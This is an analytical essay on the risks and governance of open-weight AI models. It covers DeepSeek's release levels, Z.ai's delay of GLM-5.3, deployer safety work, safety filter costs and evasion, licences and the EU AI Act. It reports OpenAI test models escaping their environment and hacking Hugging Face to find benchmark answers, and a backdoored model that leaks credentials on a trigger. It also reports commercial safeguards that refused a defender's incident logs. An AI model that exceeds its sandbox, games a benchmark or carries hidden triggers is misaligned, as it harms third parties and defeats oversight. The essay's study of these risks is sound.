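Even a model that only its developer can use may do harm. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

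### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 sets out how the company will choose between some of these options. Exame quotes the company as writing that the question is usually through which channel and under what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it. Approval to offer a model through the website or API therefore does not cover releasing its weights.

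DeepSeek tests each model it might publish without service-layer safeguards. It then compares the model with the best existing ones and gives it a level in each of four areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control):

| Level | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety tests |
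| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its red lines, applies strict mitigations and obtains its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, and DeepSeek documents a sufficient safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after mitigation. Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. DeepSeek is also considering staged releases for L2 models.

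The levels direct most of the scrutiny to models that would add most to what attackers can already download. The red lines are meant to set an absolute limit, which a purely relative test lacks. But in Liu's account, DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If several companies had already published models that cross one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek's next model could cross it too and still count as L1 because it was slightly weaker than the strongest of them. It would then skip the red-line analysis, though the ordinary safety tests might still detect the danger.

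Outsiders will also find it hard to judge whether a margin is sufficient, because DeepSeek documents it internally. The Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) quotes the company as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still young. The committee can invite outside experts, but its members come from DeepSeek's own management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and some will presumably have spent months working on the model whose release they must approve.

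### A model that is strong only at hacking

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that trails the leaders in most respects but matches the best closed models at cyberattacks. The model might be rated L1 in three areas and L3 in cyber. The L3 rating would determine what happens to the weights, because anyone who downloaded them would also get the hacking ability.

DeepSeek could still offer the model on its own servers, where filters can stop suspicious requests. To publish the weights, it would have to show a safety margin without those filters. Refusal training would contribute little to that margin. DeepSeek would need other arguments, such as that the model's attacks fail against well-defended systems or that defenders have already had time to prepare.

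If DeepSeek withheld a model because of its offensive hacking skills, a law firm that only wanted to summarise contracts on its own machines would lose the download too. In an invented example, 100,000 organisations want the weights, and 2,000 of them are security teams. Withholding the model costs each organisation an average of $500 a year, or $50 million in total. If DeepSeek instead removes the offensive skills and publishes the rest, each security team loses $5,000 a year, or $10 million in total, and the others, including the law firm, lose nothing. The second choice costs a fifth as much, but it protects people only until an attacker trains the missing skills back in.

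A real model shows that even the level can be debatable. Z.ai compared its open-weight model GLM-5.3 with other models in its *GLM-5.3* model card (2026):

| Z.ai's tests | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 (open) | Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

If Z.ai used DeepSeek's levels, GLM-5.3 would be L3 on the first test and L2 on the second. A company that wanted to publish would have a reason to prefer the second test, and could plausibly argue that an attacker needs a working exploit, not just a flaw. A cautious company would use the higher level, because an attacker might use the model to find flaws and write the exploits some other way.

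### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that customers could use the model at launch through Z.ai's API or a subscription that cost $18 to $168 a month. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for selected security partners, who had access in controlled environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay therefore mainly affected people who needed the weights.

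Z.ai's main justification was that the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than it expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. But the model's ability to exploit them improved more than Z.ai had planned.

Z.ai also presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing weights.

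Two weeks is enough to add refusals, but evidence on tamper resistance suggests they would not last long. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Its model card reports many capability scores but no test of how well the strengthened weights withstand retraining.

The delay could do more for people who maintain software, who could use GLM-5.3 to repair flaws before attackers had the weights. But two weeks is short. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and Z.ai's discoveries were spread over 269 projects. A head start helps defenders clear a backlog of old flaws, but some of the danger would have outlasted any delay because every new fix gives attackers something new to study. In Epoch AI's later tests, the model turned Firefox security fixes that did not yet exist in August into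 attacks.

A year earlier, OpenAI delayed its own open model for about as long. On 11 July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a release planned for the following week, saying the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He gave the usual reason for caution, that a developer can't take weights back after releasing them. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, roughly three weeks late.

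OpenAI did not offer gpt-oss to its customers during the delay, so everyone had to wait, which made the delay harder on users than Z.ai's. But OpenAI left the public better informed, because it published the worst-case study by Wallace and colleagues, which let outsiders examine its reasons for thinking the release was safe. Without published test results, outsiders can't tell a delay for safety from one where the company blames safety because its product isn't ready.

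### Waiting and losing

The harm from a delay is easy to exaggerate, since users still have the previous model and lose only the improvement until the new weights arrive.

Suppose a hospital has to run models on its own computers, and a new model would be worth $50 a week more to it than the old one. Its loss depends on when it can next download something as good:

| What happens to the weights | The hospital's loss |
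|---|---|
| The developer publishes after two weeks | $100 |
| The developer publishes after three months | $650 |
| The developer never publishes, but a rival releases an equal model after six months | $1,300 |
| Nobody ever publishes an equal model | $2,600 a year, for as long as the improvement would have been useful |

The third row matters because, if competitors keep publishing, one company's permanent refusal to release a model is only a delay for users. In the fourth row, every developer withholds its models, by choice or by law. The loss would then probably grow, because hosted models would keep improving while the best downloadable model stayed the same. An organisation that can use hosted models loses less in every row, though it may pay more for each answer.

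A delayed release is harder on companies when they don't know how long the delay will last. Z.ai's customers could plan around a two-week wait, but a company that knows only that DeepSeek has not yet found a sufficient safety margin cannot tell whether to wait a month, build on another model or buy hosted access.

DeepSeek's levels could at least turn some refusals to release a model into delays. The levels depend on the best current models, so a model that is L3 when DeepSeek finishes it may be L2 once the best models have improved. DeepSeek would still have to analyse the model against its red lines, but it would no longer need to document the extra margin. If the company reviewed withheld models regularly and said when the next review was due, its customers could plan better.

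### The Hugging Face investigation

Developers who withhold weights can offer hosted access instead. In July 2026, Hugging Face found that hosted access did not work when the company most needed help.

OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, with their refusals reduced. It later acknowledged that the models had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and then had to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events.

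Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to analyse the logs of an attack with frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, inside the company.

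Hugging Face did not name the models that had failed. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but Fortune (2026) says only that the model came from one of the leading American companies.

OpenAI responded by bringing Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives approved organisations more help with security work. Anthropic has a similar programme, Project Glasswing, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

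Dozens of companies had signed an open letter against early restrictions on open models. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said his company had never advocated banning them. But he rejected the claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more in areas where they have a strong advantage, and he wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question. That is a reasonable answer to the letter, but it does not help defenders when a filter blocks their logs.

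The account comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, and it concerns a single incident. Some conclusions drawn from it also go too far. Hugging Face had already detected the attack and says the open model saved days, yet Help Net Security, for example, writes that effective defence would have been impossible without leaving the guarded commercial models. Saving days is still a serious benefit when an intruder may be holding working passwords.

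Hugging Face also complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). This was true for an unusual reason, since OpenAI itself had reduced the attacking models' refusals. The incident shows that hosted safeguards can stop the victim, but it is therefore weak evidence of how often they stop ordinary criminals.

Trusted access solves part of the problem. An approved security team should get fewer refusals, but it has to be approved before an attack, and Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after it had been attacked. The team would also have to send its logs, possibly including live credentials, to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before anything goes wrong.

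That advice does not depend on developers releasing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was months behind the closed models on cyber tasks but was still good enough to analyse the logs. If developers had withheld only L3 models, Hugging Face could still have downloaded GLM-5.2.

### When a similar model is already public

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, drew the broader conclusion from the incident that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He was talking about refusals, but people also argue that withholding a model's weights protects nobody if attackers can already download an equally capable model.

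This is correct when the two models are equal, but it is hard to decide what counts as equal. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was barely better at finding flaws than DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, which scored 83.3, so holding GLM-5.3 back for two weeks did almost nothing to keep that ability from attackers. But GLM-5.3 was far ahead of Kimi K3 at exploiting flaws, so the delay did withhold a new capability.

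Independent tests also suggest that the gap in exploitation was large. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. Someone who asked only whether a capable open model already existed would have missed this difference.

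Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so another team could have started from the same files. That team would have needed a lot of skill and money. Z.ai required more simulated training environments than its developers could build by hand, so it used AI agents to make them. Withholding GLM-5.3 might therefore have stopped a criminal gang from getting a similar model, but not a well-funded state agency.

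This also makes GLM-5.2's release look riskier than its test scores suggested. More training raised the same base model's ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4. A developer that tests only the version it is about to publish can miss what others could make from it a few months later.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws, but their safeguards made them less useful to attackers than an open model would have been. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, and its own models had attacked Hugging Face the month before.

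When a truly equal open model exists, withholding a second one provides little protection but also does little harm to lawful users, who can download the first. It mainly hurts companies that have built products on the developer's earlier models and would have to adapt those products. The choice is much harder for the first developer to reach a new level of ability, because releasing its weights would add the most risk but also most help people who have no other way to run such a model themselves. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a company that withholds such a model can expect to give defenders little more time than that unless its rivals withhold theirs too.

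## Safety work and licence terms passed to deployers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, deployers take over the safety work that the provider of a hosted model does for its customers. Deployers also have to follow the model's licence, in which some developers prohibit uses that they can't prevent once the weights are public.

### The work a deployer inherits

A hospital that installs an open-weight model to summarise medical notes must first establish that the file it downloaded is the one the developer published. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a cryptographic signature, which no longer matches if someone has altered the file, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Testing the model's behaviour cannot replace this check. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to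 hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. The altered model disclosed a project's credentials when it encountered a trigger, and a tester who did not know the trigger would probably have noticed nothing.

The hospital then needs filters for questions and answers, records of what the model did, and someone to investigate alerts. It has to watch for newly discovered flaws and new kinds of misuse, and decide whether each new version is worth installing. Retraining can lag behind new threats, so Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls a deployer can change quickly, such as filters and limits on how many requests a user can send. If something goes wrong, the hospital has to work out what happened, switch the model off and perhaps go back to an older version.

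A company that runs its own model may also have to pay for any damage alone. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that such companies may lack the indemnities many hosted services offer, under which the provider covers certain legal claims against a customer.

External safeguards don't stop an attacker who runs a separate copy of the model, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes them as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

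### What an open filter costs

Several companies publish filters as open-weight models, so the hospital does not have to build its own. Meta's Llama Guard labels messages as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard labels messages by reasoning about a policy that the deployer has written, so a hospital could allow questions about overdoses that a school would block.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and general models used as filters. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells filters. The filters were tested on questions, using 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and also on answers. The table's first two result columns cover questions only, while the delay and cost figures cover checking both the question and the answer. The costs per million are calculated from the published cost of each test run.

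| Filter | Harmful questions caught | Harmless questions blocked | Added delay | Computing cost per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.61 seconds | $150 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 1.03 seconds | $180 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.32 seconds | $215, or $16 in batches |

With Llama Guard 4, for example, checking 1,400 questions cost $0.07 and checking the 1,400 answers cost $0.14, a total of $0.21, or $150 per million exchanges. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard costs $215 if a rented chip handles one message at a time, but $16 if it handles many at once. A hospital with a few requests an hour has too few to process together, so it will pay closer to the higher price.

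The main model might cost about $230 for the same million exchanges, if each uses 1,000 tokens at the 2025 average open-model price of $0.23 per million tokens. Adding Llama Guard 4 would raise the bill by about two-thirds, to $380. The exchanges would cost $1,860 at the average closed-model price, so the filter would use up only a small part of the saving from choosing an open model. Longer messages would cost more to filter.

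False alarms can cost far more than the computing does. If Llama Guard 4 blocks 2% of a million harmless questions, and each mistake wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time as in the earlier example, the mistakes cost $20,000. The other two filters blocked none of the 300 harmless questions, but Waibl and colleagues calculate that, with so small a sample, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or 13,000 mistakes per million. They also left out borderline questions, which a filter is most likely to get wrong.

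Specialist text can be much harder for safety filters to classify. On one set of legal examples in *Poly-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged an average of 63% of the harmless ones, compared with 11% for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail. A law firm that chose a filter by its score on general questions could find it unusable. Some messages are also too long for a filter to check, and the one in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which runs in a commercial product, rejects 2.1% of traffic for this reason.

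Delay depends on where the filter runs and how it works. Llama Guard 4 took 0.61 seconds in tests by Waibl and colleagues, partly because they accessed it over the internet. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 0.06 seconds per input when the filter handled eight at a time. Their own filter, which reasons without writing out its steps, was about as fast and considerably more accurate. GuardReasoner, an earlier filter that writes out its reasoning first, took 0.79 seconds.

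OpenAI acknowledges in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that its filter can be too slow and expensive to run on everything. For a similar internal filter, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content to check, and sometimes runs the check in the background while the user carries on. Deployers can do the same. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) estimates that a simple classifier based on decision trees costs $2.77 per million requests. If it passed 5% of exchanges on to gpt-oss-safeguard, the total would be about $12 per million, compared with $180 if gpt-oss-safeguard checked them all.

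This arrangement is weak because the larger filter never checks what the small one misses. A two-stage filter in the same paper, which adds a small language model to the decision trees, scored 0.91 out of 1 on attacks like those in its training data but only 0.48 to 0.57 on unfamiliar ones. Larger filters also miss harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 caught only 77% of undisguised questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 97% for gpt-oss-safeguard. When Waibl and colleagues drew harmful requests as pictures made of keyboard characters, 17 of the 19 systems they tried caught fewer than half.

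For a small firm, the computing bill for a filter is minor. Most of the expense is the staff time needed to choose the filter, adjust it to the firm's work and deal with its mistakes.

### How harmless customisation weakens safety training

A deployer can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen even when all the new training examples are harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that the choice of examples matters. It describes a 2024 study in which He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations, and found that training on them made the model less safe.

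Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model on 5,000 medical notes, each paired with a good summary. Training changes the weights to produce better summaries. The same changes may also make the model less likely to refuse requests, and training won't correct this because none of the examples shows the model refusing.

More recent work suggests that the problem goes beyond lost refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* cites a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which training on a narrow task led to bad behaviour well outside that task. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that merging or compressing a model can also weaken its protections without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. If the hospital checks only whether the summaries have improved, it will miss these safety problems.

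The loss varies with the model and the data, so the hospital has to measure it. That requires a fixed set of prompts, the original model for comparison, and a way to grade the answers. XSTest, with its 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, would be a reasonable start. Running it on both models produces 900 answers, which one person could read in 15 hours at a minute each. A filter model could do the first round of grading and leave the doubtful cases to a person.

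A test of this size detects only large changes. If the original model refuses 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts, a fall to 170 after customisation means something has clearly gone wrong, but a fall to 187 could easily be chance. The hospital should also run the test with its filters switched off, because they could hide a drop in the model's own refusals. It should repeat the test whenever it retrains or compresses the model. It will also need its own test cases, because XSTest doesn't check whether the model reveals one patient's notes to another.

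Small firms cannot run some safety tests. Judging whether a customised model gives real help with a biological weapon requires specialists and hazardous test material. Waibl and colleagues restrict access even to the harmful answers in their study, which mostly cover everyday misuse.

### What licences can and cannot stop

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let people use, modify and sell a model for any purpose if they meet simple conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that most major developers now use one of the two. Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss have Apache licences. GLM-5 has an MIT licence, so someone who uses it for fraud breaks the criminal law but not the licence.

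Other licences restrict what people may do with the model. Cooley lists bans on particular uses, limits on commercial use or volume, branding requirements, and bans on using a model's answers to train a competing one. A developer can also pair a permissive licence with a separate usage policy, as OpenAI does for gpt-oss-safeguard.

Meta's Llama licence is the best-known custom licence. Under the Llama 4 version, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the models must ask Meta for permission to use them, which Meta can refuse. Meta's terms also give people who live in the European Union and companies based there no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which can handle images as well as text. These people and companies may still use products that others build with those models.

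Neither restriction has much to do with how dangerous a user is. The first affects a few very large companies, several of which compete with Meta. The second makes it unlawful for a hospital in Lyon to customise a model that a hospital in Boston can, and it doesn't stop criminals in either city from getting a copy.

Restrictions on harmful uses are at least aimed at the right people, but they are hard to enforce. In most cases only the developer can act on a breach of its licence. It would first have to learn of the breach, which is unlikely if the model runs on a private machine. It would then have to identify the user and perhaps sue in another country, and even if it won, the user could still have a copy of the model.

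In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release. The model's Apache 2.0 licence allows modification, so publishing such a version does not necessarily breach it. OpenAI also published a usage policy with the model, but the policy did not stop people from removing the model's refusals.

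The best argument for use restrictions is that they help developers act against businesses that operate publicly. If a company sells a harmful service built on a model, the developer can threaten to sue or ask the company's cloud provider to cut it off, without waiting for a prosecutor. This could protect people from a service whose customers would never run a model themselves. The restrictions would do little to deter someone planning a biological attack, who already risks much worse than a lawsuit.

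Lawful firms, by contrast, take licences seriously. Cooley advises them to check that a licence permits their intended use, any fine-tuning and any later distribution, and to plan for changes in its terms. A firm's lawyers probably know the MIT and Apache licences already, but they have to read each custom licence. If developers want to forbid harmful uses, one standard text would be cheaper for everyone than a different list from each company.

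### Who can reduce the risk most cheaply

Legal scholars' rule of thumb for cases like this is to give the duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

The deployer is best placed to manage the risk of many everyday harms. A hospital knows who its users are and what they are supposed to be doing, and it can read the model's answers. A developer such as DeepSeek or Meta can't see any of this. Nvidia argues that risks must be managed wherever AI is deployed, as quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in this view, since it sells the chips that deployers use and would sell fewer if developers withheld their weights. But the same model does need different safeguards in a hospital and in a bank.

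When every deployer needs the same safety work, the developer is better placed to do it. If, hypothetically, 2,000 firms deployed a model and each spent $10,000 building filters and safety tests, the total would be $20 million. If the developer instead spent $1 million on a good filter and a set of tests, and each firm spent $2,000 adapting them, the total would be $5 million. The developer also knows more about how it trained the model and can employ specialists that a small firm cannot.

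The saving disappears if the developer's safety work doesn't suit what the firms do, and the false alarms on legal text suggest it often won't. A developer that gives its weights away also earns nothing directly from most deployers. If the law made it pay for all their safety work, it might stop publishing weights, and each firm would lose far more than the $10,000.

The deployer's better knowledge of how a model is used does not help reduce systemic risk, because the most worrying deployer is the attacker. A legal duty to install filters would bind a hospital but would not stop someone at home from running a model with its safeguards removed. Any measure meant to hinder a determined attacker must therefore be taken before release, when only the developer can take it.

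Developers should test for catastrophic misuse before release and publish filters and tests with the weights. Deployers should adapt these filters and tests to their own users and retest the model after changing it. A firm that modifies a model heavily should expect to do more of this work, and in the European Union it may take on some of a provider's legal duties.

Cloud companies that run open models for others could take over much of the deployer's share of the safety work. They can build one filter for thousands of customers, send it enough traffic to pay the lower batch price, and monitor all of those customers for misuse. Cooley notes that these companies may also offer contractual protections and established security controls. But a hospital that must keep patients' notes on its own machines would still have to do the work itself.

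## How the European Union divides duties between developers and downstream users

The European Union's AI Act places the duty to control systemic risk mainly on the companies that develop the most capable models, whether or not they publish the weights. Developers who openly publish less capable models have lighter duties, and few people who modify a model take on any of its developer's duties.

The Act calls a model's developer its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a company uploads its model to a platform such as Hugging Face, the provider is the company, not the platform. The company's location makes no difference, so DeepSeek has the same duties as France's Mistral for any model it offers in the EU. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement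 on these guidelines.

### What an open licence excuses

Articles 53 and 54 of the Act contain the basic duties of a provider, and Article 55 adds more for models with systemic risk. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) excuse open-source providers from some of the basic duties:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
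| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Act's recitals, which explain its rules, give two reasons for the exemption. The first is economic. According to recital 102, open models "can contribute to research and innovation in the market" and offer "significant growth opportunities for the Union economy". The second is transparency, which the recital considers high if a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. This second reason explains why the exemption covers only paperwork, and not all of it. The two copyright duties remain because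 weights do not show which books or articles a developer trained on.

The open-source exemption saves developers some work but can leave more for the companies that build on their models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures for meeting the AI Act's requirements. Developers who follow it must send these companies a model's documentation within 14 days of a request, unless the exemption applies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

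Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on an open model. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, and the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The company will then have to manage the tool's risks and document how it works. Publishing the tool as open source would not exempt the company (Osborne, *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, 2025). Documentation from the model's developer would make these duties easier to meet.

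To qualify for the exemption, the developer must still publish the model's capabilities and limitations, along with the information a company needs to build the model into a product. But the developer does not have to share its evaluation results, so the company may repeat tests the developer has already run.

### Where the exemption ends

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For language models that use all their parameters on every token, the European Commission gives a simple approximation of the training compute:

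**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the threshold. One with 400 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed it. By Epoch AI's count, which Osborne cites, 25 models worldwide exceeded the threshold in February 2025.

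A provider gets no exemption for releasing a model under an open licence if the model has systemic risk. The recital's reasons for exempting open models do not apply here, because public weights let outsiders examine a model but do not stop anyone from using it in a cyberattack. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking its defences, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. The provider must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

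A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It usually knows this before training starts, because it has to plan the computing. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot avoid the classification by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe.

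This could exempt some open developers. The Commission does not tie "the most advanced models" to a fixed level of capability, so a large open model released when closed models are well ahead might not count as one of them. The Commission can also raise the threshold as technology improves. Both reduce the danger, raised earlier, that a fixed threshold will gradually come to cover the models that ordinary users depend on.

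Compute can also understate what a model can do. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The developer generally has to count the compute used to generate those answers, but not to train the larger model. The small model could therefore gain much of the larger one's ability while staying below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, but it would first have to notice it, and by then the weights might already be public.

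### Which licences count as open

For the exemption to apply, a licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The provider must not make money from access in less direct ways either. The examples below follow the European Commission's tests:

| Licence or condition | Exemption |
|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Kept |
| Research or non-commercial use only | Lost |
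| Further permission needed above a certain number of users | Lost |
| Free for academics, paid for companies | Lost |
| No sharing of copies | Lost |
| Available only on the provider's own website, with paid access or adverts | Lost |
| Optional paid support or premium features | Kept |
| Proportionate limits on uses that seriously threaten safety or rights | Kept |
| Identity checks for security that do not discriminate unfairly | Kept |

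Meta's Llama 4 licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption because it sets a limit of 700 million monthly users. A company that publishes its weights under an MIT licence and also sells hosted access should keep the exemption, since nobody has to buy the service. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for a download counts as charging for the model, unless the company uses the data only to keep the model secure and makes no commercial gain from it.

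This definition is looser than the Open Source Initiative's. A provider can forbid some dangerous uses and does not have to release its training code. But the exemption is a poor fit for vetted downloads, because a provider can check who receives the files but must let them pass the files on to keep the exemption. This hardly matters for the most dangerous models, which would not qualify anyway.

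### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties. Under the European Commission's test, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, changes meet this test if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

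For a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the model has 400 billion parameters and a company trains it on a billion tokens of its own documents. By the formula above, this takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9, or 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than 1/5,000 of the threshold. The company would need to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach it.

Many developers do not reveal how much compute they used to train their models. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The hospital that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 medical notes falls below both thresholds. If the model has 8 billion parameters and each note and its summary total 1,000 tokens, one pass through them takes about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, and the lower threshold is more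 than 100,000 times that amount.

A modifier who exceeds the threshold must document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications exceed the threshold today, and expects the rule to matter more as people use more compute to modify models.

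The rule works well for lawful modifiers, but compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. People can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Large gains in ability may also fall below the Commission's rough threshold of a third of the original compute. The further training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 more than doubled the model's score for exploiting software flaws. If that training used less than a third of the original compute, another company could have made the same change without reaching the threshold.

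Z.ai's duties would be different, because everything a provider does after the main training run counts as work on the same model. If GLM has systemic risk, Z.ai has to reassess that risk as the model improves.

The Commission could still argue that a small but dangerous change makes someone a provider, since the one-third threshold is only indicative. But that would do little to stop an attacker, who is unlikely to file a notification, so the duty to prepare for such changes has to fall on the original developer. The Commission's reasoning supports this. It moves the duties to the modifier when a change is so large that the original provider could not reasonably foresee its effect on systemic risk. Removing refusals is easy and common, so any provider can foresee it.

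A company can also become a provider without modifying the model. Suppose a developer clearly forbids any use of its model in the EU, including inside other companies' products. If a company in Boston builds the model into software and sells it in Lyon, the European Commission treats the Boston company as the model's provider. That company would have to provide a summary of training data it may never have seen. Meta's EU exclusion for Llama 4 might not have this effect, because it still lets Europeans use products that others build with the model.

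### What the Code of Practice demands of open weights

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into detailed commitments. Independent experts wrote it, led by the chairs of three working groups. Companies can show compliance in other ways, but those that do not follow the Code may receive more requests for information and access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, as the trade site PPC Land reported.

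A signatory first defines tiers of risk for each danger, based mainly on what a model can do. It tests the model, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the signatory has to add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, also lists withdrawing or recalling a model, but neither would retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. For an open model, the assessment before release therefore matters far more than later measures.

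Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and must suit the way the company releases the model. Refusal training that is adequate for a hosted model might be inadequate for one that people can download. The company must also test its safeguards against such attacks, with as much skill as the people likely to misuse the model. This amounts to an experiment like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, and few other open developers have published one.

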